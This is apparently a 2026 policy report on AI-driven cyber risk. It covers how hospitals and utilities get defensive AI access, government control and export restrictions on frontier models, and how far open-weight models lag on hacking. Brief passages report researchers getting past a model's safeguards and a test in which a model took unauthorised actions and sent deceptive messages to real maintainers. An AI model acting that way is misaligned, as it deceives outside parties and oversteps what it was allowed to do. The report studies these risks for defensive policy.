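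AI weakens each of these limits on attackers. An attacker who hands much of the work to a model can attack more targets, and people with less training can mount attacks. Investigators lose clues that humans leave behind, such as the hours they work and the code they reuse. Because models also let attackers build exploits sooner, an organisation that takes three years to match today's best defenders may still be too slow by then.

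Defenders also get better tools, but some tools spread much faster than others. Software that reviews code is fairly easy to share because most code is written in a small number of programming languages. A tool that lists every machine or detects unusual traffic has to fit a specific network, so someone must connect it, and running it continuously costs money. Organisations with little money and few staff mostly need this second kind of tool.

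The paper draws on an earlier model by Garfinkel and Dafoe, in which extra effort by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attacker and the defender each find the same number at random, and the defender fixes the ones it finds. If each finds 10, the defender will have fixed, on average, one of the attacker's 10, leaving nine that work. If each finds 50, an average of 25 still work. The average falls back to nine when each finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. If the attacker finds 50 flaws and the defender fixes none, all 50 work, and finding more only helps the attacker.

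Organisations with money and staff can still miss urgent patches. The credit-reporting company Equifax had a security executive and an IT department when it learned of one in March 2017. Its staff updated most systems within days but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans before the company noticed on 30 July. Years earlier, an audit had recommended automatic patching and an accurate list of machines, but Equifax had not acted on either recommendation.

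Many organisations raise their security budgets only after a break-in. That would work badly if thousands were broken into in the same year, because they would all compete for the same few specialists for repairs that take years. Much of the harm also falls on people who had no say in the budget, such as a hospital's patients.

This was a forecast, and the first evidence was mixed. VulnCheck saw no matching rise in early exploitation in the first half of 2026, but it counted flaws, not victims, so its figures would not show a shift towards smaller targets.

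### How well prepared they are

A 2025 British government survey, which the paper cites, found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, one of the middle deadlines in CISA's new rules for US federal agencies. The survey also found that 40% used two-factor login and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. These figures cover businesses of all kinds, so they do not measure clinics or water companies in particular.

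Slow patching left hospitals exposed to the WannaCry attack of 2017. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but the attack reached hundreds of thousands of computers worldwide and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, while the attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom. A hospital that judges its risk by how much a criminal could earn from it will therefore underestimate the damage an attack could do.

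Ukraine faces about 6,000 cyberattacks a year, according to a Ukrainian official quoted by Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids*. That total doesn't measure how many succeeded, so the outcomes of individual attacks are more informative. Russian military hackers cut off electricity in 2015, but when hackers attacked the railway's computers in 2025, the trains kept running. The official said the country was less prepared in 2015 and had improved over time.

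US infrastructure operators have long lacked the budget, staff and time to strengthen their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Attackers had hit several US water systems by September.

### What they were offered in 2026

The first offers went mainly to specialists. In April OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for its models, and the first recipients it named were the security firms Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. Such firms can use the credits immediately, and their work on widely used software may eventually protect hospitals. Anthropic added power, water and healthcare organisations to Project Glasswing in June, but it chose those whose failure could affect very large numbers of people.

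OpenAI made a much larger offer on 3 September. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidised access, which the company wanted recipients to use within six months, along with training and technical help. It gave priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community banks, non-profit organisations and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* pointed out that none of this was cash. If 10,000 organisations shared the $1 billion equally, each would get $100,000 worth of help but could not use it to pay a technician.

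OpenAI acknowledged that access is only useful to people with the training and support to use it. It therefore started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which passes warnings about attacks to thousands of US public bodies, including hospitals and schools, and helps them respond. A first group of public-sector and water-system defenders was to get guided training and help checking and repairing flaws. The company had also offered the states and utilities affected by the water attacks up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical assistance.

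On 23 September OpenAI agreed to give Ukrainian defenders access to its security models. The defenders plan to use the models to sort alerts, read logs, list systems, and find and confirm flaws. Johnson reported a pledge of over $1 billion in subsidised use to support the agreement. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced a global commitment of about the same size and said it would extend it to partner countries, so the two pledges may be largely the same money.

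US public funding for this work had become less certain. Congress had funded its main cybersecurity grants for state and local governments, worth $1 billion, only through the 2025 budget year. These grants did not go to private organisations, so they would not have paid for a private rural hospital's security. CISA ended its funding agreement with MS-ISAC on 30 September 2025, and the centre began charging for membership. OpenAI's pilot therefore went to a body that had recently lost its main federal support.

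Other public programmes pay for tools instead of access. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) reports that ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on software that finds and patches flaws in hospital equipment. One of the agency's teams is building simulated hospitals so that engineers can test patches without putting a real hospital at risk.

Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, propose that a country first decide which services must never fail, then raise everyone's security through enforceable standards, and mobilise people outside government to help. The group includes the head of Estonia's national cyber security centre and people from banks and industry. It argues that a small country cannot match attackers' spending, because defenders' effort rises linearly while attacks get cheaper, so each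 unit of defence has to achieve more.

### Five kinds of help for one hospital

These offers differ in how much work they leave to the recipient. The table compares five general types.

| Help | Who does most of the work | What the recipient still has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Free credits | The recipient | Someone who can direct the model, check its answers and make the repairs |
| Tools that return finished fixes | The tool and its maker | Someone to approve each fix and find a safe time to install it |
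| A shared security team | Specialists who serve several organisations | Access to its systems, local knowledge and perhaps a share of the salaries |
| A managed service | A security company | A fee, a contract and someone to call in an emergency |
| Safer products by default | The product's supplier | The money to buy or upgrade the product |

Suppose a rural hospital has 150 computers and one IT employee, who can spend four hours a week on security. The hospital wrote none of its own software. Its scan workstations contain the faulty image library from the earlier example, and the manufacturer has just released the update.

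To use free credits, she first has to apply, prove her identity and set up secure logins. A model can then read the hospital's logs and help her list its machines, but its skill at searching source code is little use because the hospital has none. If the model flags 60 possible problems and each takes her half an hour to understand, she will need 30 hours, or more than seven weeks of her security time, before she repairs anything.

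A tool that returned finished fixes would help her much more. It might test the manufacturer's update on a simulated hospital, then give her an installation plan and a way to undo the change. She would still have to agree an outage with the doctors and check the scans afterwards. If that took three hours, she could manage about one repair a week. But the ARPA-H programme is still trying to build tools that do this reliably for hospital equipment.

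Now suppose the hospital joins 19 others to share five specialists. The specialists work a total of 200 hours a week, so each hospital gets ten hours on average, up from the four this one had. Once the team has updated one model of workstation, it can repeat the work at other hospitals that own the same model. Someone at the hospital still has to tell the team what it must never switch off. The arrangement is weakest at night and in a crisis. Keeping just one person on duty all the time would take 168 of the team's 200 hours, and an attack on several hospitals at once would use up the rest.

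A hospital with one IT employee can pay a managed security service to watch its network all night, which the service can do because its staff are shared among many customers. The hospital has to decide beforehand which machines the service may disconnect without asking. It can easily give permission for a receptionist's laptop, but the decision is harder for the computer that controls the drug supply. The service can then stop some attacks while the IT employee is asleep, but the hospital still depends on manufacturers to patch their products, and it has to pay for the service every year.

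Safer products would add the least to her daily work. The manufacturer could sell workstations that install tested updates automatically and require a second proof of identity from the start. But she would benefit only when the hospital replaced its current workstations, which might last another ten years. Moving ordinary office files to a large cloud provider is quicker. CSIS notes that small businesses can then expect the same standard of protection as big companies, though the connection to the cloud remains a weak point.

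*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* recommends that buyers check a supplier's security record before signing a contract. This can encourage suppliers to improve, and a customer has much less influence after signing. One rural hospital has little influence even before it signs, but twenty hospitals buying together, or a government that sets conditions for its own purchases, would have more.

For this hospital, a shared team or a managed service would probably help most in the next year, and safer products would help most over ten years. The hospital's free credits would be more useful to the specialists who serve it. OpenAI had planned since April to reach small operators through security companies, and in September it announced more than 35 products and services from its partners. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* describes them as covering areas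 such as application security and security operations, through product integrations or managed services. But OpenAI presented them as products for enterprises, and its announcement included no promise of a price that a rural hospital could afford. Providers also need the developer's permission to use its models for customers.

### Who should pay

CSIS wants the US Congress to pay for repairs at small businesses, local utilities and open-source projects, and a coalition of private companies to contribute tools, expertise and some of the money. It expects large technology companies to help partly out of self-interest. It also wants the government to make federal agencies and their contractors buy software that meets basic security requirements, starting six months after officials agree on them. This could help the hospital indirectly if it uses the same software.

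Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped develop the idea of differential access in 2025, expect less from companies. Security firms have little reason to build products for a small and fragmented group of customers, and AI developers lack the capacity and know-how to build them. They therefore want the government to lead an effort to choose whom to help first, turn models into usable tools, and get those tools to people who can run them. The government would fund some tools directly and promise to buy others that meet a set standard, so that companies have a reason to develop them. It would also pay engineers to work inside hospitals and utilities.

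Help could go first to companies with many customers, such as cloud and security providers, or to services whose failure would do the most damage, taking into account how long they need to recover. A well-protected power grid might be back in hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. A rural hospital with few patients would rank low by either measure, so it would probably have to rely on its suppliers and security provider.

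OpenAI proposes dividing the cost more widely. Its August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks governments to fund essential services that lack staff or money, and AI companies to provide "significant funding" as well as access. Its October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls on governments to encourage investment in cybersecurity and to require developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control. The requirement on users could be expensive for a hospital, and without funding, even an organisation with one IT employee would have to pay for it itself.

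The main disagreement is over how much to expect from private companies. Ee and Kraprayoon also hope for money from banks, pension funds and other investors, which would lose heavily if the open-source software they depend on became unsafe. That gives a bank good reason to fund an encryption library, but much less reason to fund a distant hospital.

Credits are a poor substitute for staff, both for these defenders and for open-source maintainers. A shared team needs salaries every year, and governments are the most plausible source of that money for hospitals that cannot raise their fees. IAPS's *After Mythos* predicts that defenders will adapt more slowly than attackers without sustained government support.

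### What the help had achieved by December

In its September announcement, OpenAI mostly counted what it had provided or organised. It had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, and participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia had attended a meeting of utility companies. Together those utilities serve more than half the US population, but that attendance figure doesn't show whether anyone's water supply became safer.

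The help for attacked water systems came closer to a result. OpenAI reported that teams could review code and settings, develop patches and confirm repairs without interrupting the water supply. It did not say how many utilities were helped, how many repairs were made, or whether any later attack failed because of the repairs. It is too early to call the larger programme a failure, because in early December it was three months old and half of the period for using the $1 billion remained.

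The August letter proposes better measures for security companies: how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks, and whether their fixes work. For the rural hospital, a programme could similarly record how many known flaws remain open after 14 days, how long the hospital takes to restore its patient records in a drill, and whether a tester can still get from reception to the scanners. If there are too few specialists to help every hospital at once, the programme could choose at random which go first and compare them with those still waiting. That would separate the programme's effect from improvements that would have happened anyway.

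Some older evidence suggests that investing in security early helps. A 2014 study by Kwon and Johnson, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites, compared healthcare organisations that invested in security before a breach with those that invested after one. Voluntary investment before a breach was the strongest predictor of good results. Organisations that choose to invest early may also be better run in other ways, so a subsidy might not have the same effect. The study also covers only security measures that predate today's AI models.

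### Dependence, shared failures and neglect

A hospital that builds its defences around one developer's free model may find it hard to switch if the developer ends the subsidy, raises the price, withdraws the model or changes what it refuses to do. TechRepublic presents OpenAI's partner products as a way to avoid this, since customers can keep the security tools they already use. However, those tools still depend on OpenAI's models unless the supplier can substitute another. The hospital should therefore ask its supplier what would still work if the model became unavailable, and keep its own logs, recovery instructions and list of machines in forms that another provider can read.

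Shared services create a different danger, because a break-in at one security company can spread to all its customers. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* warns that distributing models through such companies makes them responsible for more of the oversight. It cites a report by the security firm Guardz, which identified abuse of remote management tools as the largest threat campaign against customers' devices. Managed services use these tools to reach customers' computers.

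A competent provider will usually still reduce the rural hospital's risk, because the alternative is one employee who is asleep when an attack begins. The effect on risk for the country as a whole is less clear. If 500 hospitals each have a small chance of a break-in, they are unlikely to close on the same day, but if they all use one provider, a single break-in at the provider could close many of them. Governments should therefore set stricter security rules for providers that serve many essential services. Each hospital can limit the damage by giving the provider only the access it needs and keeping a backup that the provider cannot delete.

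Subsidies may also reward neglect. If the government pays to protect a company that ignored its own auditors for years, other companies have less reason to spend their own money on security. A supplier may do less to make its products safe if taxpayers will pay for the repairs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* proposes letting people sue a large company that lost their data if it had failed to take reasonable precautions, which the law would define. The paper accepts that the threat of lawsuits would do less for small organisations, which may be unaware of the risk or have too little to lose, and proposes subsidised security audits for them.

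That division seems sensible. Equifax could have paid to update its forgotten application, and making it bear more of the cost of failure would have given it a reason to. Fining the rural hospital might only take money from the budget that pays its IT employee. A government can still attach conditions to its help, such as turning on two-factor login, keeping an accurate list of machines and successfully restoring a backup once a year. The government should pay for the hours these tasks take, or the conditions will exclude the organisations with the fewest staff.

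## Who decides which defenders and countries get access

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI wrote the rules for its own access programme. Both companies still make most decisions about access. But between April and August 2026 the US government gained a large say in who could use the strongest models, through a voluntary scheme and export controls. Other governments had no formal role, although they run much of the same software and face the same attackers.

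### The executive order of 2 June

In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 organisations to Project Glasswing because of security concerns and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. About five weeks later Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations, after what it described as several weeks of working closely with the government and others.

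President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) the same day. Under the order, officials develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government such a model up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

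Participation is voluntary, and the section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company left off the list of partners could not use the order to challenge its exclusion. Another section requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

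The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, has a narrower role. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, building on nearly two years of joint testing. These commitments let officials examine a model before release, but they don't give CAISI a say in which hospitals or security firms may use it. The government influences who gets access through the order and by helping to review applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access.

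### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed any compulsory licence, the Commerce Department used a different law to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered even foreign employees working in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

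The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Kim (2026) reported in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned, in a letter Reuters obtained, that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws Fable 5 had found for Amazon. The company ran that comparison itself and wanted to make its product available again, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

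On 26 June the government let about 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad. It had also added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless coding more often.

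OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. Two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, and on 26 June it released the model to about 20 organisations, which it did not name. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. A White House official denied having given OpenAI a "green light" and said none was necessary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

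A company can challenge an order in court, but it has little to challenge if it chose to follow a request. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued over the export controls, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives that argument some support. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that using software remotely does not count as exporting it, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The law firm thought the government's fear of foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but knew of no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner in the world.

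The best argument for the government's action is that it was fast. If the weakness had been as serious as the government feared, waiting for Congress would have left an expert-level hacking model within reach of criminals for months. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but objected to a letter that arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon without specific reasons.

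### Rules that applicants cannot read

On 4 August officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to go over the voluntary framework the order had called for. The White House did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called this "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

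The public knows about the framework only through leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models. The list of trusted partners is also secret. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, argued that these decisions should be made where people can see and question them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

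Developers could train a model to pass a published test, which is a good reason to keep the tests secret. Hiding the rules for choosing partners is much harder to justify. For example, telling a water utility that it must serve a million people and keep its staff accounts secure to qualify for access would not help it attack anyone.

The review may also shorten defenders' head start. IAPS put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. If a review delays access by the full 30 days, defenders lose between a seventh and a third of that lead. They lose less if the developer would have spent those weeks on its own tests anyway, and companies were reportedly told to submit models nearly ready to launch.

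### Picking winners in the security industry

Early access to the best model is worth money to a security company because it may help the company find flaws, publish research and build products that its competitors cannot match. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also pointed out that selective access lets the two developers sell dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of Project Glasswing's launch partners, compete with many security firms that were not launch partners.

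Nobody has yet shown that a firm lost customers because it lacked access, and in June Axios treated the question as one to watch. The developers also had a good reason to start with large companies, whose fixes protect the most people. But without published criteria, a firm that was passed over cannot tell why. Aspen Digital, a programme of the US non-profit Aspen Institute, argues that such firms must guess whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships, and that this erodes trust in the developers.

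Smaller AI laboratories have a similar worry about the government's framework. Those that release open-weight models told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seem to have official approval.

### Three proposals for sharing the decision

Aspen Digital's proposal, Responsible Advanced Access, borrows from coordinated disclosure, in which people who find a software flaw keep it private but handle it under public rules. A public framework would set out who is eligible, what recipients must do in return, the order in which they get access, who coordinates it, and the consequences for misusing a model. Aspen Digital suggests several existing bodies that could run the framework, including the US standards agency NIST and the councils through which each infrastructure sector works with the government. All four authors work at Comcast, a large US internet provider that would have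 a strong claim to early access under the proposal's criteria.

IAPS would have the federal government take more of the lead. A task force led by the Office of the National Cyber Director and the National Security Council would identify where access would most help national security. The White House would then negotiate agreements with developers covering present and future models, so that chosen agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators would not have to apply again for each new model. The agreements would include cheaper models, because IAPS estimates that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller ones. IAPS says the plan would advance the White House's national cyber strategy. It favours government leadership mainly because officials see classified threat intelligence and know which systems depend on which others, while developers mostly have to guess.

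BSA, the software industry's trade association, wants a looser approach. Its paper *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models* calls for a voluntary, phased release with one consistent process, clear criteria and coordination between countries. The most capable and influential defenders would get access first, and many of them are likely to be large software companies.

The table compares these three proposals with the two arrangements already in use. The last column is partly inference, because none of the proposals directly addresses who is to blame for a bad choice.

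| Arrangement | Who decides | Main criterion | Appeal | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone, as in April | The company | How many people a recipient's repairs would protect | Only what the company chooses to offer | The company, mainly through its reputation |
| Executive order | Developer and government together | Unpublished | None under the order | Unclear, since each can blame the other |
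| Aspen Digital | A public process run by an existing body | The harm if a recipient failed, or its ability to find important flaws | Not specified | Whoever runs the process, for its rules; recipients, for misuse |
| IAPS | Federal officials, through agreements with developers | Importance to national security | Not specified | The government, for its priorities |
| BSA | Companies and governments, voluntarily | Capability and influence as a defender | Not specified | Unclear |

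Suppose a Portuguese company makes the control software for 300 water plants, 40 of them in the United States, and a developer refuses it access. If the developer decides alone, the company can only ask again. Under the executive order, the company would not know whether the developer or an American official had refused it. IAPS's plan might grant it access because of the 40 American plants, but the other 260 would count for little. Aspen Digital's published criteria would help the company most, because it could show that a failure would endanger the public and that it has engineers to make repairs, but it would still need someone to hear its case.

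A useful appeal would have to be quick, since access that arrives after six months may be worth little. The company appealing would need a written reason for the decision, a reviewer who had not made it, and an answer within perhaps two weeks. Anthropic gives general reasons for refusing applicants to its Cyber Verification Program and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access later, but its guidance does not describe an appeal process.

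### Which countries got in

Outside the United States, access went mostly to close allies and large institutions. The table gives the main steps in 2026.

| Date | Recipient | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| April | UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview, for testing |
| Mid-May | Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system | Reportedly, the promise of a briefing, not the model |
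| 1 June | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Reportedly, a place in Project Glasswing |
| By 3 June | European Commission | OpenAI's agreement to provide GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| 2 June | About 150 organisations from more than 15 countries | Places in Project Glasswing, once they met its security requirements |
| September | Ukrainian defenders | OpenAI's agreement to provide its security models |

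The entry for ENISA relies on unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The evidence for NATO is even weaker. Latent Space's summary of Anthropic's announcement cites unnamed sources who said the company planned to give access to NATO and to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That June plan doesn't prove that NATO ever used the model, particularly since the export controls followed ten days later.

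Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) points out that most of the world's governments and central banks got no access. They still benefit from repairs to widely used products, but Glasswing members are unlikely to search for flaws in software a country wrote for its own tax office or hospitals. Officials in these countries also have to rely on other people's published reports to judge how serious the danger is.

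### The risks of letting more countries in

Giving more organisations access to a model makes leaks like April's reported intrusion into Mythos Preview more likely. A government that receives a model to protect its power grid could also use it against a neighbour or its own journalists. The developer can look for such misuse in its records of how the model is used, but a security agency will not want a foreign company to read them.

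Excluded countries may reasonably doubt that Anthropic is equally cautious about all military and intelligence customers. US agencies had access to Mythos Preview, and the official who decides which models are covered runs the NSA, an intelligence agency. The NSA may be the best judge of what a hostile state could do with a model, but it also has its own reasons to value unfixed flaws.

Even careful recipients can cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions in its summer tests, and Nolan reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them, some involving deceptive messages to real software maintainers. The institute had deliberately switched off important safeguards and given the models internet access. It is one of the world's most experienced testers, so a ministry that had never handled such a model would probably do worse.

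These risks are a better argument for strict conditions than for exclusion. A developer could run its model on a country's critical code to look for vulnerabilities and return only the findings, as Anthropic's Claude Security does for companies. The country would have to show its code to a foreign firm, but neither its spies nor a thief could direct the model.

### Access that a government can withdraw

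In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey considered the June export controls alongside the espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. They concluded from the campaign that advanced models already mattered to attackers and might soon matter as much to defenders. The export controls showed that the United States could cut off its allies' access to such models within hours. Countries that rely on foreign models could therefore lose them for defence while attackers went on misusing ordinary commercial accounts and open-weight models.

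Most countries cannot realistically build a rival to the leading AI models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind those models, and a single training run may cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper protection. A country could use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model on its own computers as a fallback. It should practise switching to the fallback before it needs it. They estimate that suitable computers would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. The country would need these as well as the model's files, since the maker of one large open-weight model recommends running it on at least 64 specialised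 chips. The fallback would be weaker than the best closed models, but it could still read logs, sort alerts and review code.

They also want governments to negotiate guarantees like those for energy supplies, with published criteria for any restriction, advance notice and exceptions for allies. They cite satellite navigation as a precedent. The United States kept the power to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe spent heavily on its own system, Galileo, even though the two had been allies for decades. France's president warned after June that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

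The June suspension may have been a single mistake that was soon corrected. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that they are generalising from one case, but expect governments to reuse a power that has worked once. The damage may not have been large either. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that security companies were frustrated, but Anthropic's other models kept working, and most defenders had never had access to Mythos 5. A withdrawal in a few years would do far more harm if hospitals and power companies had come to rely on such a model to stop attacks as they happened.

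### What middle powers can do

Chatham House, a British think tank, describes two options for middle powers, which are countries with some influence but no leading AI developer. They can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access. Or they can work together by sharing warnings, sending joint teams to help in emergencies and bargaining with the developers as a group.

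Aligning with the United States is the faster way to get a model, and some governments will think the terms fair. But it does not guarantee lasting access. In June, British users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, even though Britain is among the closest American allies and its AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview before almost anyone else abroad. Chatham House therefore favours coordination among governments. A network of government AI institutes already includes the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya, and a bloc of paying customers has more influence over a developer than any one of them.

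Coordination would not produce a model either. If Washington told a developer to cut off foreigners, American law would require it to comply, however many customers complained. But the group could share the cost of a fallback and ask for its terms before the next crisis. An even cheaper option for a government with little money is to fix the unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet that most successful intrusions exploit. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a pound spent on this almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model.

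## Autumn 2026: open-weight models and the rise in attacks

Once anyone can download a model with abilities similar to a restricted one's, access rules no longer work and defenders lose their head start. A model with abilities similar to Claude Mythos Preview's became available to download between August and early November 2026, four to seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Attacks by people using AI also rose sharply that autumn. According to the best description of these attacks, they were mainly cheap automation of old methods, although the timing suggests that the downloadable models caused the rise.

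### The June warning

On 22 June the heads of six cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes countries warned that AI would soon transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They told company boards to treat this as a business risk, and asked for familiar measures such as faster patching and stronger login checks.

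News reports gave the warning a timeframe that the statement itself does not contain. Quartz (2026) wrote that the agencies expected abilities like those of Claude Fable 5 to reach the public within twelve months, and CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* put it at "within the year". CyberScoop also noted that the agencies cited no secret evidence and that outside experts had been saying much the same for months. It added that open models had usually run six to eight months behind those of the largest developers.

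Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concluded that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from malicious users. If so, defenders could most usefully ask how many months they had left to prepare.

### How to measure a gap in months

To say that one model is six months behind another, researchers first put both on the same scale of ability, then convert the difference into time. The first step is hard because different models often take different tests. The US testing centre CAISI uses an approach inspired by item response theory, NIST explains. Exam boards use this theory to compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form, a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty:

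chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model one unit better succeeds 73% of the time. Researchers choose the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results. Estimates based on only a few tasks are less certain. In July, CAISI and Britain's AISI had only ExploitBench's 41 tasks for estimating the overall hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so their estimate had a wider margin of error than those for other models.

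In the second step, AISI finds the closed model with the most similar results and counts the months between the two releases. Import AI (2026) reports that on 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* included a second open model and put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on cyber ranges, where a model has to sustain a long attack.

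Epoch AI measures the lag differently, using scores on its cybersecurity index. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare this with 157 for GPT-5.4, from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, from April. The best closed models therefore passed 160 six to seven months earlier, which is the lag given in the title of Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

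But Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. AISI measures the gap from one release to the other, which makes it only about four or five months. Epoch's figure measures how far behind the best open model was in mid-October, and it grows by a month every month until a better open model appears. The gap between release dates is a better measure of a head start, because an attacker can use a model from the day its files are public.

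### Why hacking has a different gap

Epoch AI found in May that open models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January. This seems to show that they lag further behind in hacking than in other work. But part of the difference may come from the method, because Epoch's general figure is an average over several months, while its hacking figure describes one model on one date.

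CAISI found the opposite order for GLM-5.2, whose overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and whose hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The model was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. Which gap is larger depends on the model and on what the tests contain.

Even within cybersecurity, the gap varies by skill. In June, two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading US models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). A month later, Kimi K3 did not take full control of the program with any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best comparison models did so with 20 on average, TechInformed reported. Open models had nearly caught up at finding flaws but were still far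 behind at the hardest part of exploiting them. This temporarily favoured defenders, who need to find flaws more often than they need to exploit them.

Copying from closed models may explain some of the pattern. Researchers at Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the answers of closed US models, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. The Decoder suggested that such copying might also explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. Closed models answer ordinary questions freely but refuse many hacking requests, which may leave fewer hacking answers to copy. If so, the safeguards on closed models slow down rival developers as well as criminals. Nobody has shown how much of either model's ability came from copying.

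### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Adding Epoch's lag of six to seven months puts the end of the head start between 7 October and 7 November, but the actual date depends on which model counts as a match.

| Model | Public from | Time after 7 April | Who could cut off an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April | Less than a month | OpenAI |
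| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | About four to five months | Nobody |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | 4 November, as a download | Just under seven months | Nobody |

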